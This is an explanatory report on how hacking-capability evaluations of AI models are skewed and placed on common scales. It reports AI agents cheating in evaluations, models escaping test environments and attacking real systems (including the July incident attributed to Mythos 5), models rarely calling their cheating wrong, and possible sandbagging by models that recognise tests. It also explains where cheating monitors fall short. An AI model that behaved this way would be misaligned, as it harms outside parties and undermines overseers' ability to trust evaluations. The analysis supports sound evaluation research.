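CAISI switched off the developers' filters for its July 2026 comparison of closed models, but a scaffold that suits one model better than another could still affect the gaps between their scores.

Developers' test set-ups may not match the products they sell. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" for what others call a scaffold, describes how OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment during internal hacking tests in July 2026 and compromised some of the company's research systems and some outside systems. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that replacing its research set-up with the scaffold and standing instructions of its released product could reduce its models' tendency to attack systems outside the agreed scope more than 100-fold. The scaffold and instructions can therefore affect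 which targets a model attacks as well as how well it attacks them.

The same paper recommends that every published score identify both the model and the scaffold, including any changes to the scaffold during a run. It cites research in which scores differed more between scaffolds than between models, and in which changing the scaffold reversed the models' ranking. Disclosure would let readers see when a gap between two models might come from their scaffolds, though scores from different scaffolds would still not be comparable. A stronger check is to run the leading models in a common scaffold and again in their developers' tools. If the ranking is the same both times, it probably does not depend on the scaffold.

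## How do refusals, cheating and model versions distort a comparison?

A model can score below its ability because it refuses tasks, or above its ability because it cheats or already knows the answers. A published score may also belong to an older version of the model or to a compressed copy. Testers can reduce most of these distortions, but their methods differ. The largest measured effects come from cheating. In one study of 22 models, more than a third of successes involved cheating.

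### Refusals and filters

Suppose a model refuses 20% of tasks and solves 60% of the rest. It scores 48% and ranks below a model that attempts every task and solves 50%, even though the first model is more skilled.

To limit this effect, CAISI turned off the system-level safeguards on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its July 2026 capability tests. Anthropic says it is standard to run cyber evaluations without the cyber safeguards in the models' released products. However, CAISI left model-level safeguards on for every model and did not test any version with its trained refusals removed, so a model could still lose points by refusing a task.

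In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the narrow tasks, mainly those in reverse engineering. AISI repeated the refused tasks a few times to avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of skill.

How often a model refuses depends on how the task is presented. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, although these required it to develop exploits. If two testers describe similar tasks differently, a model that tends to refuse may do much worse in one test than in the other.

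Those ten tasks were part of a separate test of safeguards, in which CAISI used the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with their filters on. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to a maximum of 300, before the model or its filters blocked further work. The count measures how much help a customer could get. It doesn't measure skill, because a filter can stop a strong model and a weak one at the same point.

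Scores with the filters off show what someone with unrestricted access, such as a member of the developer's staff or a thief, could do with the model. A ranking that mixes scores with filters on and off doesn't show what people could do in either case, because it compares one model's skill with another developer's filters. CAISI added no filters to open-weight models even in the safeguards test, because people who run such a model themselves would not have any.

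### Two versions under one name

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on its ranges and published the results a month apart. The newer one completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten, up from none. In May, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times and Cooling Tower not at all, which matched the earlier checkpoint but fell short of the newer one. The change on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower completions make a real improvement more likely, and AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

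Epoch AI identifies the newer checkpoint as the one Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing participants on 7 April. AISI's first results therefore described a weaker model than the one those companies were using. Epoch AI combined scores from many tests and estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

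Testers can avoid this confusion by naming the checkpoint they test and testing again when the developer changes it. Epoch AI lists the two versions of Mythos Preview as separate models, but not every tester has tested both. For example, Epoch AI's data from CTI-REALM, Microsoft's test of writing rules that detect attacks, cover only the early version.

### Where the model runs

Testers usually use a closed-weight model through a service that its developer controls or approves. With an open-weight model, they must choose the hardware, numerical format and settings themselves, and a mistake in any of these can make the model look weaker than it is.

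CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, using the settings recommended by the model's developer, Z.ai. It ran the model in a compressed format called FP8, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16. This saves memory but can lose some precision. CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai appeared to use it for its own customers.

To check its set-up, CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), and reproduced the results. The matching scores make a serious error in the set-up unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about hacking, where a model may take hundreds of dependent steps and small losses of precision have more chances to affect the result.

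Settings can affect scores even when the model runs correctly. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21.4% in CAISI's early July report and 24% in the later assessment of Kimi K3. Either new attempts or different settings could explain a change of that size.

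The British and American institutes began testing Kimi K3 before its developer had released the weights, and according to NIST, the way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, whereas they based other models' estimates on more tasks in more areas. Kimi K3's estimate therefore had a wider confidence interval, and it could be too high or too low if the model is better or worse at browser exploits than at other hacking tasks.

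### How often models cheat

AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. In July 2026 it published a study of how five models behaved in its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives each model's cheating rate, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs.

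| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is 6.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 if the runs are independent. Neighbouring models in the table are too close to tell apart. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks how developers train their models has a substantial effect.

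These rates count attempts to cheat, so readers cannot subtract them from the models' scores. Some attempts failed, and AISI's manual checks are meant to catch the rest. As far as AISI knows, none of the successes it has reported came from cheating. AISI has not published scores with and without the cheating runs.

AISI found the attempts with an automated monitor, a language model that read each run's actions and reasoning. AISI refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and used known examples of cheating to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

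The monitor may miss more cases in some models than in others because the evidence available to it differs between models. Opus 4.7 varies how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it wrote none for 87% of its detected cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of its cases. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

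Anthropic's models had the lower rates in this study, but that order did not hold in the tests that led to AISI's security incident later in July. In those tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, over similar numbers of runs (43 and 35). Most of Mythos 5's actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents reused what it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The incident is too unusual to rank the families, but it makes it hard to defend a general claim that Claude models cheat less.

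Faults in a test can also encourage cheating. In the July study, one model faced a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, and it tried so persistently to reach AISI's test systems that it set off a security alert. In some of the runs behind the later incident, AISI found that an error in the instructions had led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

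### How cheating changes a score

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, measured how much cheating can inflate results. It gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the tasks without it.

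Cheating raised some models' scores much more than others'. The average pass rate was about 1.6 times the honest solve rate, but for some models the ratio was as high as five, and one model did not cheat at all. Differences this large can easily reorder a ranking. However, each model had only 23 tasks per set of instructions, so a fivefold difference could mean that a model passed five tasks and solved only one of them honestly.

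Earlier audits found much less cheating. According to Kouremetis, NIST found it in 0.3% of records from Cybench, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Older models and different test conditions may explain part of the difference. AISI's lower rates are unsurprising because its tasks are private, so their solutions should be harder to find.

A simple remedy is to tell models not to cheat. In Dreadnode's tests, the strictest instructions listed the prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating would count as failure. These reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often under at least one of the warnings. Kouremetis also found that the kind of cheating changed, so a tester who looked only for the most common kind could overestimate the improvement.

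Testers who find cheating must decide how to score it, and this decision can matter a lot. For example, when METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
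|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same attempts. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The tasks did not involve hacking, but AISI calculates time horizons for hacking in a similar way, so its results could have the same problem if its staff did not check for cheating.

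Each rule for scoring cheating has a drawback. If testers count cheating as failure, they may underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it lost all its data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for finding flaws in the test.

Such credit is arguably fair when the shortcut uses a weakness that a real target might have, since real attackers don't follow rules either and finding an unintended route into a system is a hacking skill. That reasoning doesn't cover shortcuts that depend on something that exists only because there is a test, such as a published solution. Removing the shortcut and rerunning the task would be more informative than any of the scoring rules.

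AISI has since changed its tests in ways that should reduce cheating. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how AISI designs them. A newer model may therefore score lower than expected because it had fewer shortcuts or fewer legitimate tools.

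### How models obtained their flags

A model can submit a correct flag without either cheating or carrying out the intended attack, for example if a badly built task leaves the flag where anyone can read it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traced how six models obtained their flags on 240 challenges from four public collections, including Cybench. Three were American (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three were Chinese (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max).

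All six models worked in the same scaffold, with a limit of $3 per attempt. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately labelled the steps of each run. The researchers then looked for where the flag first appeared and checked whether the model had exploited the target before it. Security researchers reviewed a sample of 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of those that the model had not demonstrated an exploit.

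The 1,056 flags in the study fell into three groups:

| How the model obtained the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack, and the target then revealed the flag | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, which human reviewers confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither an attack nor valid reasoning supported the flag | 16.2% |

Of the 171 unsupported flags, 151 were exposed, meaning the model could read them without a demonstrated exploit. Another 17 came from the model's memory or an outside source. Most of the unsupported flags were therefore due to flaws in the tasks, which a tester could often fix by hiding the flag better.

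Counting only the flags backed by an attack lowers every model's score by 17.4–22.6%. These are probably percentage points, because the models recovered flags in about 76% of usable runs, and removing 27.1% of those flags would lower the average by about 21 points. This rule also removes answers that models reached by valid reasoning. Removing only the unsupported flags would lower the average by about 12 points.

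Although all the scores fell by similar amounts, the order of the models changed. The correlation between the rankings before and after the corrections was 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. It was 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on challenges from Hack The Box, a training platform. The models recovered most of the flags on Hack The Box, so their scores were probably close enough for small corrections to change their order. The correlations are also very uncertain because they are based on only six models.

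The correction depended far more on the collection of tasks than on the model, averaging 11.4% on one collection and 29.8% on another. Milner and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting scores for each test instead of applying a fixed penalty to each model. On Cybench, 31.0% of the recovered flags were unsupported. NIST's figure for cheating on the same test is much lower, but the two are compatible because reading an exposed flag may not break any rule, and NIST's figure covers all attempts, not only the successful ones.

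Testers have no quick way to find unsupported flags. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that searched for keywords in the command that produced each flag. It raised an alarm for 29.0% of the unsupported flags and 28.2% of those backed by an attack, so it was almost useless. The same command can be part of a real analysis in one run and reveal an exposed flag in another.

### Remembered solutions

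This method can detect only part of the contamination, so the 17 flags from memory or outside sources may understate the problem. If a model remembers how to solve a puzzle and then carries out the attack, its flag counts as genuine, but the score overstates how well the model would do on a new puzzle.

Comparing scores on old and new puzzles can reveal this hidden effect. *CTFusion* (2026) tests models in live competitions, before anyone has published solutions. Milner and colleagues report that the agents in that study scored 14.4% on the older NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% on live challenges. Contamination may explain much of the gap, but the live challenges could also have been harder. In another comparison, giving an agent web search raised its score on the old puzzles from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags came from public solutions.

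Contamination changes a ranking only if it helps some models more than others. Newer models may have been trained on more published solutions than older ones, and two model families released at the same time may have been trained on different websites.

Private tests, which avoid most of this risk, can rank models differently. In CAISI's software tests, Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified (87.1% to 81.0%) but lower on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private (60.7% to 78.0%). The two tests cover different kinds of programming, so contamination is only one possible reason for the change in order.

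### Recognising a test

A model sandbags when it conceals its true ability, for example by failing a test on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model might sandbag a hacking test because a high score could lead its developer to retrain or withdraw it. The model would first have to recognise that it was being tested.

Leading models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures this ability, cites an earlier study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best of nine models would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, or 95% when the transcripts showed agents at work. Models can probably recognise many hacking tests, because these involve agents and a hidden flag is an obvious clue.

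A model that recognises a test may score higher, because it may be more willing to attack targets it believes are fictional. In incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation, although a mistake had connected it to the real internet. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, but according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it appears to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the test.

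The evidence that models can recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that they deliberately fail hacking tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that leading models already have many of the abilities needed to underperform deliberately, including imitating a weaker model. In its experiment, one team trained models to underperform on certain tasks, and another team tried to identify them among normal models. A password restored the trained models' full performance, so the researchers knew how much ability each was hiding, but testers of commercial models have no such password.

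Sandbagging, or deliberately failing a task, could change the ranking of model families only if some did it more than others. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports findings by Neo Research that Chinese models recognise safety tests and adjust their behaviour. These findings are a reason to check whether sandbagging differs between families, but behaving more cautiously in a safety test is not the same as deliberately failing a hacking task.

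Testers also can't correct the scores with a single measure of test recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured it in six ways in open-weight models and found that the results were barely correlated, so a model that seems highly aware by one measure may not by another.

A small amount of sandbagging could reverse a close result. GPT-5.5 solved 14 more of the 285 tasks in CTF-Archive than Mythos Preview did. If Mythos Preview deliberately failed that many, about one task in 20, it could have matched GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is much larger and would be harder to explain as sandbagging by GPT-5.5. Sandbagging can only lower a score, so it casts more doubt on a finding that a model lacks an ability than on a finding that it has one.

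## How are results from different tests put on one scale?

Testers rarely run every model on the same tests. They drop a test once the best models score near its maximum, so newer models often have no score on the tests that older models took. Some tests are private, some models are available only to selected partners, and a long attempt can cost hundreds of dollars. Even CAISI's July 2026 results table, which covers only five models, has no ExploitBench score for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

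Averaging each model's available scores would favour models that took only easy tests. Analysts use three methods to avoid this. CAISI estimates models' ability and tasks' difficulty together. Epoch AI uses a similar method on whole tests instead of single tasks. AISI and Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

### Ability and difficulty in the same units

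CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty on one scale. It was originally a method for analysing exams. Each model has an ability θ (the Greek letter theta) and each task has a difficulty *b*, both measured in points. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*b* − θ)/400))

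If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the exponent is 0. Since 10^0 is 1, the chance is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. If the model is 200 points ahead, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, the chance is 1 ÷ 1.316, or 76%. A model 400 points ahead has a chance of 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%, and one 400 points behind has a 9% chance.

Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. CAISI calls its figures "Elo" after the chess rating system, which uses the same formula. Only differences between scores matter, because adding 500 points to every model and every task would leave all the predictions unchanged.

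To estimate the values, CAISI starts with a table of which models solved which tasks, and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit those results best. The table can have gaps, because the calculation needs only the tasks that each model attempted. An invented example shows how this links models that took different tests:

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not run | 1,000 |
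| B | 91% | 50% | 1,400 |
| C | Not run | 76% | 1,600 |

Suppose that all tasks within a test are equally hard, and that the old test's difficulty is set at 1,000. Model A solved half of the old test, so its ability is also 1,000. Model B solved 91% of it, which puts B 400 points higher, at 1,400. B then solved half of the new test, so that test's difficulty is also 1,400. Model C solved 76% of the new test, which puts C 200 points above its difficulty, at 1,600. A and C have no test in common, but the method still places C 600 points above A and predicts that C would solve 97% of the old test.

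The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. Suppose B had seen some of the old test's solutions during training and would otherwise have scored 76%. With that score, its ability would be 1,200, and C's lead over A would shrink from 600 points to 400, even though A's and C's scores stayed the same.

Saturated tests also make poor links, because one lucky success changes a model's estimated ability more when its score is near the top. On a 40-task test such as Cybench, going from 20 tasks solved to 21 adds about 17 points to the estimate, but going from 36 to 37 adds about 55. CAISI's cyber scale depends partly on Cybench and CVE-Bench to connect recent models with older ones. It is less sensitive to a single result than this example, because many models took more than one test.

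### Does one number describe hacking ability?

The formula assumes that a model with a higher θ is more likely to solve every task, whatever skill the task requires. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are a good test of that assumption, because Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but trailed it on CTF-Archive.

CAISI's scores can be converted into points by treating all the tasks in a test as equally hard. Mythos Preview then leads by about 116 points on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 leads by about 39 on CTF-Archive. GPT-5.5's lead could be luck, since its 95% interval runs from about 100 points in GPT-5.5's favour to 22 in Mythos Preview's. But even a 22-point lead for Mythos Preview would be far below 116, so the gap between the two models seems to depend on the test. The standard errors on ExploitBench are probably too small, as explained earlier, but if they were four times as large, the difference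 between the two gaps would still be nearly three standard errors.

A single scale must combine the two gaps into one, and a simple average would put Mythos Preview 38 points ahead. Mythos Preview would then have a 55% chance of solving tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. That understates its lead in exploit development and ranks the two models in the wrong order on the puzzles. CAISI's estimate also uses other tests, but it has the same problem as long as each model has only one θ.

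A single score works better when the gaps between models are large. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored below Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on both tests, so it would rank below them however CAISI weighted the two. GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 on CAISI's scale and on AISI's narrow tasks, but closer to the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's ranges.

An alternative is to estimate several abilities for each model. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does this for general tests, using multidimensional item response theory to give each test-taker four abilities. It cites an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, as a sign that more than one dimension is needed even when comparing only AI models. For hacking, one ability might cover exploit development and another the skills that short puzzles require. But each ability needs enough tests to measure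 it, and CAISI's cyber scale uses only four tests.

The formula also assumes that, once a model's ability is known, its success on one task gives no further information about its success on another. ExploitBench violates this assumption because its flags are successive steps. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found similar dependence between questions in the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of general tests. Treating dependent results as independent evidence makes a score look more precise than it is. The same study found that common reporting practices underestimate how closely benchmarks are related, which somewhat supports the idea of a shared ability.

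Despite these problems, a simple average is no better, because it also reduces each AI model to one number and leaves its assumptions unstated, while a statistical model makes them explicit. In a 2026 report, NIST recommended explicit statistical models for AI tests, partly because they estimate each question's difficulty and can reveal faults in a benchmark.

### Objections to CAISI's scale

CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. That figure gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so it doesn't measure hacking ability alone, though readers could easily take it that way. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 avoids this problem by fitting a separate scale for cyber.

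The only cyber test in the May report's results table is CTF-Archive. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on a subset of its tasks and used item response theory to estimate a score of 32% for the whole test. The score therefore comes partly from the statistical model it is supposed to inform, which is a reasonable objection, though item response theory was designed for test-takers who answer different questions and CAISI marked the score as an estimate. The method works well if the subset is typical of the test, but the estimate would be wrong if DeepSeek V4 Pro was unusually weak or strong on the kinds of puzzle left out, and a single ability value (θ) could not correct it.

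The choice of tests had a much larger effect. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, the model looked more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI says it fixed its set of tests in advance and did not select them by their results. It also used two tests whose questions were not public, to reduce the chance that models had seen the answers.

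That is a good answer to the charge that CAISI picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad, but it does not show that CAISI's tests are the right ones. Neither of the two non-public tests measures hacking, and CTF-Archive, which does, is public.

The published margins of error do not cover the choice of tests. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an overall score of 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5 an overall score of 1,260 ± 28. If the 460 points between them correspond to eight months of progress, a margin of 28 points is about two weeks, while changing the tests moved the estimate by six months.

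Outsiders also need more detail to check the calculation. In May CAISI promised a fuller account of its method "in the near future". The July report describes the method in much the same terms but adds an explanation of the trend lines. CAISI draws these through the models that set a new record for their country, starting with OpenAI's o1. A lag in months therefore depends on a few record-setting models as well as on the score of the model being assessed.

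CAISI's main advantage is control over the test conditions. It used the same basic scaffold for the models it compared and gave them equal token budgets, up to 1 million weighted tokens per attempt on CTF-Archive. The weighted total includes everything a model writes but only part of what it reads. Scores that CAISI measured itself are therefore easier to compare than scores from several testers.

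### Epoch AI's index of hacking ability

In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into the Cyber-ECI, a hacking version of its Epoch Capabilities Index. It took most of the scores from other organisations' publications, reading some off charts. As a result, the index covers much more than CAISI's four tests and includes private tests that outsiders cannot run.

The index uses a model's score on a whole test instead of its results on separate tasks. The general formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is close to CAISI's but adds a slope for each test:

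expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and α is the slope, which measures how sharply the test separates models near that difficulty. In Epoch AI's example of two general tests of equal difficulty, a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. CAISI's formula gives every task the same slope, which requires less data but ignores differences in how sharply tasks separate models.

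The points on Epoch AI's general index are also arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index currently includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores fall between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to tell how strong or weak a model is from scores near 0% or 100%. The Cyber-ECI is a modified version of this index, so these details may differ.

Epoch AI adjusted the scores for tests on which 100% is out of reach. It divided CyberGym scores by 0.95 and ExploitGym scores by 0.65, its estimates of the highest achievable scores. Opus 4.6's 74% on CyberGym therefore became about 78%. The ExploitGym estimate is less certain, but Epoch AI found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

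Scoring rules also differ between tests, from average success to pass@16. The index can still combine these scores, because a generous rule makes a test look easier and so lowers its estimated difficulty. But all scores on the same test must follow the same rule, so when OpenAI changed the set-up of its capture-the-flag test, Epoch AI treated the old and new versions as two tests. For ExploitBench, Epoch AI used the better of each model's results with and without coaching on each vulnerability.

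Epoch AI used the index to estimate that the April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. To get such a figure, an analyst draws a straight line through earlier models' scores and finds when the line would reach the new model's score. For example, if the trend rose by two points a month, a model 14 points above it would be 7 months ahead.

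Mythos Preview was very probably ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Subtracting GPT-5.5's 3 months from Mythos Preview's 7 doesn't give Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, because each figure compares a model with the trend at its own release date. The subtraction would work only if both models had come out on the same day.

Much of Mythos Preview's rise came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench. Epoch AI left out two results that would probably have helped the model further: its completion of Cooling Tower, for which AISI had not published an average number of steps, and a set of Anthropic's own exploit tests with no known maximum score.

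The Cyber-ECI also assumes one underlying ability, and it includes a test of defensive work, CTI-REALM. Epoch AI warns that its general index may give a low score to a model that is very capable in one specialised area. The Cyber-ECI could likewise give a low score to a model that was excellent at exploits but poor at all other hacking tasks.

Tests that several developers use are especially useful to such an index. On one of these, CyScenarioBench, Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark completed none. The test was too hard for the last two models, but their scores don't show by how much, so their places on the scale depend on easier tests. Epoch AI still uses the index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies it to open-weight and closed-weight models.

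### Turning human times into a time horizon

A time horizon measures ability in a unit that people can understand without knowing the tests. The tester records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A common way to describe the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *k* measures how steeply the chance of success falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. This is item response theory with human time in place of an estimated difficulty, which has the advantage that a task's difficulty does not depend on which models took the test.

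Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of one hour and *k* is 1. It succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. If *k* is 0.5, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is less than four minutes. Readers who aren't told which success rate a time horizon uses could therefore misjudge it by a factor of four or more.

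AISI now focuses on the 80% rate. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given up to 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that resemble AISI's narrow tasks and take an expert 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models' horizons over time to estimate how long the horizons take to double.

AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Horizons grow about 2.8-fold a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded these trends, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting change of pace. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's results for software tasks.

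Lyptus Research ran a separate study with ten security professionals and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With 2 million tokens per task, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours.

The studies agree fairly well about recent growth, but their absolute figures are much harder to compare. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters found a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models. At Lyptus's doubling rate, six minutes would have grown to about 16 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out, so most of the jump to three hours probably comes from changes in method. Peters acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons*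 (2025) that the models had only one attempt per task and that the human times were weak estimates.

Errors in human times do not always affect the doubling rate. If testers estimated every task at twice its true length, all the horizons would be twice as long but would double just as fast. If they overestimated only the long tasks, recent models would appear to have improved faster than they had. AISI has only a few human timings for its longest tasks, which matter most for recent models.

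*BRIDGE* (2026) tries to reduce the need for human timing by using models' performance to predict how long people would take. Its tests include Cybench. This approach could make long tasks cheaper to label, but times predicted from models' results cannot be used to independently check whether the same tasks are hard for models and people. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

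### How budgets and long tasks change the horizon

The token cap has a large effect on a model's horizon. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. At the study's doubling rate, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

Some of the rise may be luck, because the model retried only the tasks it had failed, so its score could not fall. The summary lists no group of tasks longer than 6.8 hours. If no task was longer than that, the 10.5-hour figure is an extrapolation.

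Short and long tasks also differ in kind. In the Lyptus study, the shortest tasks ask for terminal commands and take people between five seconds and a few minutes. Tasks from CyberGym, which require an input that triggers a memory error, take roughly three to six and a half hours. A model that does badly on the CyberGym tasks may be weak at that kind of problem rather than at long tasks in general.

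AISI's fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens probably makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models benefit most from extra tokens.

Choosing a success rate involves another trade-off. An 80% horizon is shorter than a 50% one, so more of the available tasks are close to it in length, and it is more useful to someone who needs reliable results. But it is also more sensitive to faulty tasks. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would only just reach 80%.

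AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, so it could not see where Mythos Preview's success rate began to fall. It estimated its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts and recalculating the horizon. The upper limits for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were very high because the data contained almost no failures on long tasks, so the method could not show which of the two was ahead, although it was good at showing how fast models had improved.

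Item response theory has the same problem with the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy range, and the 95% interval for its success rate starts at 76%. CAISI's formula would therefore put its ability at least 200 points above the range's difficulty, with no upper limit. The range shows that GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, which never completed it, but measuring the gap would require tasks that each model solves only some of the time.

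## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

In 2026 the best open-weight models mostly matched the hacking scores of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap varies with the test, and nobody can calculate it yet for the hardest attacks, because no open-weight model has completed them. Governments track the gap because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with a given ability.

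### Turning scores into months

To calculate the gap, a tester finds the earliest leading closed model with a score similar to the open-weight model's on the same test, then counts the time between their release dates. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On AISI's short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the gap was four months.

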